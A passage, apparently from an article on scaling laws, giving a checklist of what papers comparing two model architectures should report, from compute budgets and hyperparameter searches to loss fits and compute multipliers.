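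Their checklist is meant for any scaling law. For a comparison of two architectures, a paper should report at least the following:

- The budget that both sides share, and how the researchers counted parameters and FLOPs, including token tables and attention.
- The rule for every shape hyperparameter, with the actual dimensions of each model.
- The origin of each recipe, and which architecture it was first tuned for.
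- The search ranges, number of trials and best settings for each architecture at each size, including any best value at the edge of its range.
- The estimated excess loss at both ends of each ladder, and the variation between random seeds.
- The final loss of every run, with a note of which points the fit leaves out and whether any come from before the end of the learning-rate decay.
- The equation and fitting method, with results for both shared and separate loss floors.
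- The compute multiplier at each measured budget, with an interval, and a test on larger models left out of the fit.
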